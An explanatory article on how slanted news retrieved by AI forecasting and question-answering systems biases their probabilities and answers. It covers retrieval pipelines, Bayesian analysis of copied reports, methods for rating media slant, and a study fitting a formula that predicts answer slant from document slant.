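# How slant in retrieved news affects AI forecasts and judgments

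## How retrieved news enters an AI forecast, and what counts as slant

AI forecasting systems use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March or a besieged town will fall. A language model is trained on text up to some date, so on its own it has no information about later events. Most forecasting systems therefore add retrieval, which means they search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. For current events, these documents are mostly news articles. Chatbots that summarize politics or answer voters' questions also retrieve news this way.

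Slant is a systematic tendency in selection, emphasis or wording that favors one side or outcome, even when every stated fact is true. A forecast based on slanted articles may be biased in the same direction, and a person who is given only a probability, such as 43%, cannot see where the bias came from. Most experiments that try to measure the effect of slant on forecasts date from 2025 and 2026.

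### From a question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that came close to the accuracy of a crowd of human forecasters when tested on 914 resolved questions (those whose outcome is now known). The system's models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the paper documents every step, including the prompts, and later systems keep most of the steps. An invented question, whether a besieged town will fall by the end of the month, can illustrate them.

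GPT-4 first writes search queries from two prompts. One requests queries directly, but it tended to miss considerations. For an election, it produced queries about polls but not about campaign money or the economy. The other prompt therefore makes the model break the question into sub-questions. Six queries from each prompt, plus the question itself, go to the news services. Slant can enter at this step, before any articles are retrieved. A question about whether a town will fall is likely to produce queries about assaults and advances, which probably match stories about attacks more readily than stories about a quiet front.

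Two services, NewsCatcher and Google News, then return their top ten articles for each query, which makes up to 260 articles before duplicates are removed. The system accepts each service's default ranking and takes only articles in English, so later steps cannot recover anything the English-language press leaves out. Halawi and colleagues chose these two services from five candidates by having GPT-4 score the relevance of each one's results on 24 open questions. They did not consider range of viewpoint when choosing.

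GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system drops everything rated 3 or below. The model gets only the title and the first 250 words, which cuts the cost by about 70%. On a sample of 169 articles, this shortcut caught 73% of those that GPT-4 judged relevant from the full text, and 65% of the articles it passed were relevant by that standard. If an article opens with the assault and doesn't mention the failed river crossing until the twelfth paragraph, the model rates it on the assault. The filter also rates articles one at a time, so it cannot detect when nearly all the articles it keeps favor the same side. Showing the model only the start of an article also gives the headline more influence. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the framing of Chinese news headlines shifted four models' judgments of how misleading and how severe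 the headlines were, and that supplying the article reduced the severity bias by 54 to 80%.

GPT-3.5 then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words, with instructions to keep whatever helps with the forecasting question. The articles averaged about 1,090 tokens, or very roughly 800 words, so the summaries leave out most of the text. Attributions ("according to the ministry") and qualifications are easy to cut. It is unclear how often the summaries dropped them, since the team chose its summary prompt by the accuracy of the final forecasts.

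The forecasting prompt includes the fifteen most relevant summaries, starting with the most relevant. Following the prompt's instructions, the model restates the question, lists reasons for "no" and reasons for "yes", rates the strength of each, and weighs them to reach a first probability. It then checks that probability for over- or underconfidence and against the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general, before giving a final answer. Considering both sides offers some protection against slant, but the model can draw reasons only from its general knowledge and those fifteen summaries. If the summaries contain little support for one side, the model's reasons for that side will be weak.

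The system collects six such forecasts: three from GPT-4 under different prompts, and three from a version of GPT-4 that the team fine-tuned on reasoning whose forecasts beat the human crowd's. It averages them, halving the weight of whichever forecast lies furthest from the median. Averaging reduces errors that differ between forecasts, but not a lean that all six picked up from the same summaries. If only one forecast escapes the lean, it is likely to be the outlier and lose half its weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that agents that share a model family or a collection of documents supply less independent information than their number suggests.

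Newer systems leave more of this to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search separately, each choosing its next query based on what it has already found. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical correction moves probabilities away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. These steps change how slant can affect the forecast. One-sided early results can steer later queries, and a slant shared by all the agents produces no disagreement for the supervisor to investigate. The correction applies equally to confidence justified by the evidence and confidence produced by slant. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the search tool returns five articles by default, each as a snippet of about 280 characters, and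 the agent picks which ones to open, so it chooses based on even less text than the 250 words used in 2024. Some designers try to build in caution. For example, the prompt in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to assess how credible each item's source is and which way the item pushes the forecast.

### Slant, falsehood and the model's own leaning

Suppose an attacking army takes two streets in the east of a town and loses a bridge in the north on the same day. An outlet that reports only the streets slants by selection, or equivalently by omission. If it reports both but gives the bridge one line at the bottom, it slants by emphasis. It can also slant by wording alone, for example by saying that troops "storm" the streets and "reposition" away from the bridge. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which presents a tool for analyzing media bias, treats tone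 as one category of framing and has another for framing that changes depending on which politician or other actor is in the story.

None of these outlets has printed anything untrue. A false report that the town has already fallen is a different problem, and checking the claim against other evidence can expose it. Slant passes a fact-check. Nor can one read it off the balance of a text, because events themselves are often lopsided: on a day when the attackers took two streets and nothing else happened, an article that mentions only their gains is simply good reporting. The word "systematic" in the definition matters for this reason. Slant shows itself over many reports, in comparison with what happened or with what others covered. (Ratings of whole outlets are a rough stand-in for that comparison.)

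The model may also be slanted before it receives any article. Its no-retrieval baseline is its answer to the same question without retrieved documents, and any slant in that answer comes from training. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) separate this slant from the effect of news in forecasts about the war in Ukraine. They ask a model each question with little more than a market overview and current prices, ask it again with news added, and attribute only the difference to the news.

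Hedging, the most common of a model's own habits, doesn't necessarily favor a side. Halawi and colleagues give an example in which their system forecast whether Kevin McCarthy, the ousted Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by November 30, 2023. On the last day, the system estimated a 20% chance that he would, compared with the human crowd's 1%, even though it had same-day articles stating that he had made no announcement.

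Khandoga and colleagues also use a simple model to describe how slanted sources combine. Each source provides a signal x = z + β + ε, where z is the true state of affairs, β is the constant shift of the source's information environment, and ε is random noise. The language model's answer, before conversion to a probability, is a weighted average of its prior belief and the signals. Adding articles from the same environment averages out ε but not β, so the answer moves toward z + β as the articles outweigh the prior. A source with a different β can counter this shift, which is why leaving out a whole group of sources may do as much harm as loaded wording in the ones included. The team calls the weighted average an idealization, since a real model processes text in sequence and the order may change the weights.

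### How far should the forecast move?

News should change a forecast, so a shift after reading it is not in itself a sign of a problem. When Halawi and colleagues removed retrieval from a version of their system built on unmodified GPT-4, its error score rose from 0.186 to 0.206. However, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models anchored on rumors. Propagation is the part of the change in a model's answer caused by the slant of the retrieved text rather than the facts in it. Isolating it requires knowing how far the facts alone should have moved the answer.

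In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 towns in the besieged town's position fall and 80 hold, so the forecast before any news is 20%. An outlet that favors stories about offensives reports an "advance" at 90% of the towns that will fall (18 of 20) and 60% of those that will hold (48 of 80). Of the 66 towns with such a report, 18 fall, so the forecast after reading the report should be 18/66, or about 27%.

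A reader might instead think the outlet is neutral and assume that it reports an advance at 90% of the towns that fall but only 30% of those that hold. This reader expects 18 reports from the first group and 24 from the second, so the same report leads to a forecast of 18/42, or about 43%. The forecast has risen by 23 percentage points, of which the evidence justified 7 and the other 16 are propagation.

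These figures come from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two frequencies. That ratio is 90/60 = 1.5 for the outlet as it is and 90/30 = 3 for the outlet as the trusting reader imagines it. Suppose the search returns three copies of one report. The second and third are certain to match the first, so their ratio is 1 and the right answer stays at 27%. The trusting reader who counts them as three independent reports multiplies by 3 three times, which gives odds of 27 to 4, or 87%. A reader who knows about the slant but counts the copies the same way still gets too high an answer, because 1.5 cubed is about 3.4, which gives 46%.

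An informed reader also adjusts the forecast when the outlet reports no advance. Of the 34 towns where the slanted outlet reports none, only 2 fall, so the right forecast there is 6%. Over all 100 towns, the informed reader's forecasts average exactly 20%, the true rate, while the trusting reader's average 29%. A slanted outlet therefore does not bias a reader who knows its habits, though it provides less information than a neutral one would. The harm comes from misreading the outlet, which retrieval makes easier because a search returns the articles that exist and does not show the days on which the outlet had nothing to report.

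Copied news articles are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the archive, so many of the matching articles were missing. Most matches came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

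Many reports fall between a reprint and independent work, such as a wire story to which a local reporter has added two phone calls. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite the standard result that k reports with normally distributed errors that correlate at ρ count as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports thus count as three at ρ = 0, one and a half at ρ = 0.5, and one at ρ = 1. The paper also gives exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports when the dependence among them is 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The rule "Count each source once" is therefore correct for reprints but discards information from all other reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction on all 744 problems in which the reports erred independently,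 and their answers ended up further from the exact ones.

Some language models, like trusting readers, are more likely to accept a claim when several outlets repeat it. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, so that no model could have prior knowledge of them. Moving from one report to three identical reports from different outlets raised acceptance from 6% to 71% in the small model Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could be chance, and accepted none of the claims when a note said that the reports were one wire story. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when a note said that they were rewrites of one story. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that repetition can flip a model's preference between sources, and that prompting does not sufficiently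 prevent this.

Stronger models do better, but unevenly. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources conflict and one has a better record. When asked directly, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source almost every time. When the researchers swapped the two records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides in every case and Qwen3.8-27B in none. Whether reports had independent origins changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one percentage point, but changed those of the older GPT-5.4 by 70 points. A model can evidently account for a source's reliability while neglecting whether reports are independent. The scenarios are also easier than real news because they state each source's record, whereas news articles don't mention how often their publisher has reported advances on towns that did not fall.

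Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real articles, so researchers need a substitute. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare the shift in the model's forecast with the shift in human forecasts on the website Metaculus, across 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. They argue against scoring a single update by the final outcome. If the news makes an event 60% likely, 60% is the right forecast, and a forecaster who said 100% was overconfident even if the event happened. That seems correct for one update, though outcomes are informative over many questions. Human forecasters are an imperfect standard because they read the news too, and a slant they share with the model won't show up in the comparison.

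The models in that study were small open ones, and they mostly changed their forecasts too little. The best model matched the direction of the crowd's shift in only 35% of cases. Updating too little can hide propagation. A model that treats the slanted outlet as neutral, but updates only a third as much as it should under that assumption, ends at about 28%, so its forecast looks almost perfect.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem by presenting the same facts with different slants. Because the facts are the same, any difference between the resulting forecasts is propagation of the slant. This works well for slant in wording and emphasis. Slant through selection is harder to test, because the two versions contain different facts and the experimenter has to decide what a sensible reader would infer from what is missing.

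### Accuracy and lean

Forecasters score themselves mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the towns they put at 30% fall. Directional bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, which shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Here are three invented sets of forecasts for the same five towns.

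| Town | Outcome | Scattered forecasts | Leaning forecasts | 40% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | held | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| B | fell | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| C | fell | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| D | held | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| E | held | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Directional bias | | +2 points | +12 points | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.254 | 0.064 | 0.240 |

The scattered forecasts hardly lean at all, because a bad miss on town A cancels a bad miss on town B, and yet they score worse than a constant 50%. The leaning forecasts overstate the chance of a fall by 12 points on average and are by far the most accurate. Saying 40% every time gives perfect calibration, since two of the five towns fell, and no lean, but it cannot tell a doomed town from a safe one. (Five towns suffice for the arithmetic. Judging anyone's calibration in earnest takes hundreds of forecasts.)

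The Brier score equals the square of the directional bias plus the variance of the errors, so a modest lean contributes very little to it. In the scattered set, the lean accounts for 0.0004 of 0.254. Khandoga and colleagues found much the same in real forecasts, with squared bias making up 2 to 9% of their models' total squared error. They measured most of those errors against prices on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and read the price as the event's probability. A benchmark that reports only Brier scores could therefore miss slant almost entirely. The lean still matters to anyone who bases many decisions on such forecasts, because it pushes all of those decisions the same way, whereas scattered errors tend to cancel out.

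## How the slant of news is measured

Researchers who study retrieved news usually look up a rating of the outlet instead of scoring each article. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three language models with web search for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every day for a week. They reduced each link to its web domain, such as bbc.com, and took that domain's political lean from a public database. This method takes little work, even for thousands of links, but it assigns the same slant to everything an outlet publishes. Other methods score articles by their words, the groups they cite or the people who share them.

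### Ratings of whole outlets

The database in that audit belongs to Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American website whose reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each outlet. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, they score four things from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The outlet's economic views and social views each count for 35% of the total, and the balance of its straight news and the lean of its opinion pieces each count for 15%. An outlet with scores of −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0, in that order, gets a total of about −4.3, which MBFC calls "Left-Center".

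These weights make the rating mostly a measure of the outlet's politics. An outlet with perfectly balanced news pages and a score of +6 on everything else would total 5.1, which is "Right". An outlet whose straight news promoted only right-wing views, but which scored 0 on the rest, would total 1.5 and count as "Least Biased". Hardly any real outlet scores like that, but a search tool retrieves mainly news reports, and their balance is a small part of the rating.

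AllSides, another American company, rates outlets on a scale from −6 to +6. Panelists from the left, center and right each score an outlet, and AllSides averages the scores within each political group before averaging the groups. It also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary Americans rate headlines and articles without seeing the outlet's name. A review has full weight for seven months, 55% after fifteen months and 10% after two years. Ratings can still change sharply. AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site, from "Lean Right" to "Left" after six reviewers read 15 of its headlines and seven of its articles, so any study that used the old label put the site on the opposite side from its current rating.

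Ad Fontes Media rates news outlets by scoring individual articles. According to its *Methodology*, three analysts, one each from the left, center and right, separately score an article on a scale from −42 to +42, compare their scores, adjust them if they wish, and take the average. An outlet's score is a weighted average of its article scores, with highly biased and low-quality articles counting for more. The company keeps the exact formula secret.

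Reliability ratings are different from measures of slant. The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on matters such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. MBFC has a similar score, from 0 (best) to 10, in which failed fact-checks count for 40%, sourcing and transparency for 25% each, and one-sidedness for 10%. An outlet that told only one side of every story but had an otherwise perfect record would get 1.0, which still earns the label "High" for factual reporting. Restricting a search to reliable outlets therefore removes a good deal of falsehood but not much slant.

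### Citations, phrases and audiences

The economists Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo wanted to measure slant without relying on anyone's opinion of an outlet. In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), they counted how often news outlets and members of the US Congress cited the same think tanks and advocacy groups. The members already had ideology scores based on their votes. An outlet that cited these groups in the same proportions as a moderate Democrat got roughly that Democrat's score.

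In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured a newspaper's slant by whether its phrases more closely resembled those of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. For example, Republicans tended to call the tax on inheritances the "death tax", while Democrats called it the "estate tax".

A simplified version of their calculation uses only these two phrases. Suppose that, per 10,000 words, Democrats say "death tax" once and Republicans say it five times, while Democrats say "estate tax" six times and Republicans three times. A newspaper prints "death tax" twice and "estate tax" four times. With Democrats at 0 and Republicans at 1, the first phrase puts the newspaper at (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25 and the second at (6 − 4)/(6 − 3) = 0.67. Each phrase is weighted by the square of the gap between the parties, here 4² = 16 and 3² = 9, so phrases with wider gaps count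 for more. The newspaper's score is (16 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.67)/25 = 0.40, or two-fifths of the way from the Democrats to the Republicans.

Now suppose the newspaper quotes a senator's attack on the "death tax" to rebut it, so that the phrase appears three times instead of two. The score rises to 0.56, even though the newspaper disagrees with the senator. The method also needs a lot of text, since a single article may contain none of the phrases. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) applied a related measure to a million articles from 48 outlets and found that right-leaning outlets used more Republican language, but it pooled each outlet's articles for a whole year.

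Audience scores ignore the text altogether. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and calculated, for more than 129,000 web domains,

P = (r − d)/(r + d),

where r is the share of the Republicans in the panel who posted a link to the domain and d is the share of the Democrats. If 3% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats posted one, P is +0.2. CNN's score is −0.132, which means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to share it. The site of a local news station in Oklahoma City gets +0.297, more than twice as far from zero. Oklahoma votes heavily Republican, so the score probably reflects where the station's audience lives more than how it reports. Yang and colleagues also warn that zero on this scale need not mean politically neutral.

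### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples, in this case articles marked left, center or right, and then labels new ones. In *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), Ramy Baly and colleagues noted that articles from one outlet mostly carry the same label, so a classifier can do well by recognizing the outlet's style. Their classifier did much worse on outlets that were missing from its training data, so they added training steps that discouraged it from using clues to the source. The problem is worse when the labels come from outlet ratings. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020), for instance, took its fairness labels from Ad Fontes ratings of whole news sites.

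Language models can score an article without this kind of training. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared several programs with human labels on news articles, and a GPT model given no examples agreed best with the labels overall. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored transcript segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers trained a neural network on those scores and used it to score 408,464 episodes from six American stations. Human coders largely agreed with GPT-4o, and four other models with different political leanings gave similar results.

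The scores varied widely between shows on the same station. On Fox News, the talk show *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and the news program *Special Report* 68.1. On MSNBC, *The Rachel Maddow Show* averaged 30.5 and *Morning Joe* 40.0. A single rating for each station would hide a gap of 16.5 points at Fox News and 9.5 at MSNBC.

Researchers also ask models to rate outlets by name. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) gave GPT-4 only web addresses, and *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for the model to treat its training data as evidence. In such tests, the model reads no news and repeats what it has learned about the outlet's reputation, which may include the published ratings themselves.

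Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) ran the most informative test of these ratings in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. They asked three open models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and GPT-OSS, to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, and compared the models' ratings with MBFC's and with surveys that reported results separately for each political camp. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the three models for the American outlets. A correlation of 1 means two lists put the outlets in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

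| Models' ratings compared with | Political lean | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

The models classify outlets as left or right broadly as Democrats and Republicans do, but there is no such agreement about which outlets are credible. MBFC's credibility ratings correlate at 0.72 with those of Democrats and at −0.47 with those of Republicans (the second figure was not statistically significant), so the models may have learned the experts' view, including its distance from that of Republicans. Some of the partisan gap could also be a reaction to the outlets' names, which were shown in YouGov's poll on trust but hidden in the AllSides blind survey on political lean.

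In Germany, the models' ratings of political lean correlated at 0.89 or more with those of every group, including people who reject the mainstream media. The language of the prompt made little difference to accuracy. GPT-OSS was slightly more accurate about factual reporting when prompted in English, but Wenzel Neves and colleagues found no other significant effect. GPT-OSS also gave usable answers to 94% of English prompts, compared with 89% of German ones. The researchers' main worry was that the models might have memorized existing ratings. GPT-OSS named AllSides or MBFC in 1.8% of its explanations, so some of the agreement with MBFC may come from MBFC's ratings being in its training data.

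*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave models the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages. The 2024 models flagged 85 to 97% of the sites NewsGuard considers unreliable. But among the sites NewsGuard considers reliable, they wrongly rejected right-leaning ones much more often than others. A search tool that used such a model to screen out bad sources would tilt its results to the left.

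### How well the measures agree

Different measures of slant mostly rank outlets in a similar order. In *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), annotators hand-coded 15 articles from each outlet, and the outlet averages correlated at 0.92 with MBFC's scores and 0.95 with those of Ad Fontes. The audience scores of Yang and colleagues correlate at 0.94 with similar scores from Facebook, 0.77 with MBFC, 0.74 with AllSides and 0.49 with the opinions of paid crowd workers. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) found nearly the same correlation with AllSides, 0.75, for its own audience scores. Audience measures evidently agree better with one another than with judgments of content.

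Scales that correlate highly can still differ on how far an outlet leans, though. The hand-coded Fox News articles averaged 0.63 on a scale that ends at 5, which is 13% of the way to the right-hand end. MBFC rated the same outlet 8.0 out of 10 (80%), and Ad Fontes rated it 11.24 out of 42 (27%). The scales use different units, so whether retrieved news counts as "strongly" slanted can depend entirely on which scale the researcher used.

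Changes in slant over time are even harder to measure. An earlier study measured the slant of cable stations by their guests' campaign donations and found that Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election. Dutta and colleagues scored the language used on the stations and found that Fox moved 6 points to the right, while CNN moved 8 points to the left and MSNBC 12. Both findings could be correct, since a station can invite more Republicans and also treat them more harshly.

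All these correlations compare outlets with each other, so they would stay high even if articles from the same outlet differed enormously. This is the largest problem for research on retrieval, because a forecasting system reads about fifteen articles, and the outlet's average may describe none of them. Ad Fontes Media's *AP* page, for example, lists scores for 25 recent items from the Associated Press. They range from −12, for a report on the dismissal of the US attorney general, to +1.67, for one on Russia's response to an American peace plan. The agency's overall score is −2.59, in the "Middle" category.

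Averages can also hide slant when left-wing and right-wing content cancel out. Poynter (2023) published an example from Ad Fontes in which the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* scored closer to the center than *The Wall Street Journal* because it had both strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing episodes. A search that returned two or three of those episodes could lean far left or far right.

### Four hard cases

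Outlet ratings and audience scores label a neutral report as partisan when it appears in a partisan outlet. A classifier that has learned the outlet's style may make the same mistake. Human panels and language models that read the article can recognize that it is neutral, provided they don't react to the outlet's name. Blind surveys therefore remove the name, and experiments on language models address the same problem by attaching different names to the same text.

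The opposite problem arises when only one side covers a true story. Each article may be accurate and evenly worded, so that phrase counts, classifiers and careful readers all score it as neutral. The slant lies in which outlets cover the story, so measuring it requires a record of what other outlets reported that day. Ad Fontes often samples several outlets on the same day so that its analysts can notice omissions. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) tries to automate this kind of comparison. The choice of subject can also affect an outlet's measured slant. Dutta and colleagues found that the three broadcast networks came out nearly neutral partly because they used milder language on every topic, and partly because they spent about 75% of their airtime on crime and on a residual category that included weather and sports.

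A wire report often appears under the name of an outlet that didn't write it. If a conservative site and a liberal site both carry the same AP story, outlet ratings give identical words opposite slants. It is also unclear which way agency stories should move an outlet's score. *It's All Relative* (2023), which scores biased language with a model trained on Wikipedia, left agency articles out because their plain style would make the outlets that carry them look less biased than they are. By contrast, AllSides's *Associated Press* page describes a 2025 review in which AP stories contributed significantly to a local outlet's left-leaning rating.

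The two methods disagree because they count different things. A model that looks for loaded language finds little in agency copy, while the AllSides panels also object to the choice and order of facts. One reviewer complained that an AP story about an 85-year-old French widow in immigration detention did not say until halfway through that, according to the government, she had overstayed her visa. A retrieval system that judges articles by their first 250 words, like the one Halawi and colleagues built, might never process that sentence. But panelists' own politics also affect their ratings. In AllSides' review of the AP in May 2026, the two left-leaning panelists gave it −2.5 and −2.2, both right-leaning ones gave it −3.0, and one from the center gave it −4.2. AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that the agency's overall rating is now −2.93, just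 short of "Left", while Ad Fontes places the agency in the middle.

A left-right scale may capture almost none of the slant that matters in coverage of a foreign war. Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) defines its categories of bias by the policy positions of current US elected officials. MBFC acknowledges that its scale suits the United States best, and 70% of its score concerns economics and social values. Phrase measures depend on speeches in Congress, and audience scores depend on American voters. None of these methods measures whether a report on a besieged town favors the attackers or the defenders, so two outlets with identical American ratings could favor opposite sides. Researchers who study war coverage therefore count how each side's actions are framed, or compare news from different countries and languages. These methods measure something closer to the constant shift β in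 the model of Khandoga and colleagues, which is a property of an information environment and has no left or right.

### The same ten articles under four measures

Suppose a forecasting system has to estimate whether a US government shutdown will end by Friday, and its search returns the ten articles below. The outlet ratings are MBFC's labels, as listed by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, converted to numbers using Yang and colleagues' method. Left-center and right-center outlets get 0.33, and left and right outlets get 0.66, with a minus sign for those on the left. The articles and the scores in the last two columns are invented. Both scores run from −1 to +1. The first score is a reader's judgment of left-right wording, and the second is a reader's judgment of how strongly the article suggests that a deal is near.

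| Article | Publisher's rating | Writer's rating | Left-right wording | Suggests a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP report on AP's site | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Same report at Fox News | +0.66 | −0.33 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Same report at New York Post | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Same report at Newsmax | +0.66 | −0.33 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Fox News, own report | +0.66 | +0.66 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Washington Examiner | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
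| Reuters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Washington Post | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| NPR | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Average | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The search leans right if the researcher rates the sites that published the articles, and left by the same amount if they rate the organizations that wrote them. Counting the AP report once, under the AP's own rating, gives −0.05, which most people would call balanced. The reader's scores for wording come out slightly left, even though the Fox News report is neutral.

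The last column matters most for this forecast, and no left-right measure can detect it. Outlets on both sides have quoted party leaders who say talks are going well, so a system that balanced its sources by political lean would still read mostly hopeful news. Whether that hope is slant depends on how the talks are really going, and no score computed from the ten articles alone can show that.

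## Political questions answered from left-leaning and right-leaning texts

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) gave language models short political statements, each plainly liberal or plainly conservative, so that disputes about how to rate a text would matter less. They set the share of each kind at every position in the retrieved list and recorded which of two answers the model picked. Their main result is a formula that predicts the slant of the answers from the slant of the texts.

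### Setting the mixture

The statements come from TwinViews-13k, which pairs a liberal statement with a conservative one on each topic. The researchers sampled 200 topics, used Copilot to write a neutral question for each, and checked the questions by hand. One question is how animal agriculture affects society and the environment. The conservative answer is that eating meat is a personal choice and the industry provides food and supports rural economies. The liberal answer is that the industry does great environmental harm and people should move toward plant-based diets.

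For each question, the system searches the liberal and conservative statements separately, so it has relevant candidates from both sides. It then randomly chooses which side fills each place in the model's input. If a place gets a conservative statement with probability m, its slant is E = 2m − 1. The slant is +1 if the statement is always conservative, −1 if it is always liberal, and 0 if either is equally likely.

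The model gets two, three or five documents. With two, the researchers tried six values of E at each position, for 36 combinations. They tried 64 combinations with three documents and 243 with five, and ran every combination on all 200 questions. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

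The model has to reply with the letter of one answer. Its score is

R = (c − l)/n,

where c is the number of conservative answers, l the number of liberal ones and n the number of questions. The score runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). A refusal adds nothing to c or l but still counts in n. With 200 questions, one answer that switches sides changes the score by 0.01.

### The propagation formula

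Take the case of a single document first. Let R₊ be the model's score when every document is conservative and R₋ its score when every document is liberal. If the coin picks a conservative document with probability m, the expected score is mR₊ + (1 − m)R₋. Since m = (1 + E)/2, this becomes

R = E(R₊ − R₋)/2 + (R₊ + R₋)/2.

The first part is a weight times the slant of the document, and the second is the model's own leaning when the documents are evenly mixed. Writing w for the weight and L for the leaning gives R = wE + L. With k documents, each place has its own weight:

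R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + error.

With one document, the coin toss guarantees a straight line whatever the model does, so the formula can be tested only with two or more. In that case, the same algebra produces an extra term proportional to E₁E₂, which matters if the effect of one document depends on what the other argues. The formula omits this term, so a good fit means that the documents' effects roughly add up.

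An example with two documents shows how the weights affect the score. It uses illustrative values, not estimates from the experiment: a weight of 0.5 for the first place, a weight of 0.3 for the second, and a leaning of −0.15. If the first place is conservative 80% of the time (E₁ = 0.6) and the second 40% of the time (E₂ = −0.2), the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.2) − 0.15 = 0.09, or 109 conservative answers and 91 liberal ones out of 200. Swapping the two percentages leaves the number of conservative documents unchanged but lowers the score to 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.15 = −0.07, or 93 conservative answers and 107 liberal ones.

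With an even mixture at both places, this model would still score −0.15. To score zero, it would need conservative documents about 59% of the time at both places.

The paper describes L as the model's intrinsic bias, but L cannot be the leaning the model shows without documents. Llama scored −0.72 without documents. When an ordinary search supplied one document per question, the documents leaned slightly liberal, at −0.12. Adding their slant to a constant −0.72 would have moved Llama further left, but its score rose to −0.30. A weighted average, like the one Khandoga and colleagues use, explains this better. If the document gets 70% of the weight and the model's prior leaning gets 30%, the score is 0.7 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × (−0.72) = −0.30.

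### How well it fits

To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights from four-fifths of the combinations and predicted the scores of the rest, repeating this until they had a prediction for every combination. For the political questions, R² was between 0.899 and 0.987. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the average. The average error was 0.030 to 0.081, equivalent to about three to eight answers out of 200 switching sides.

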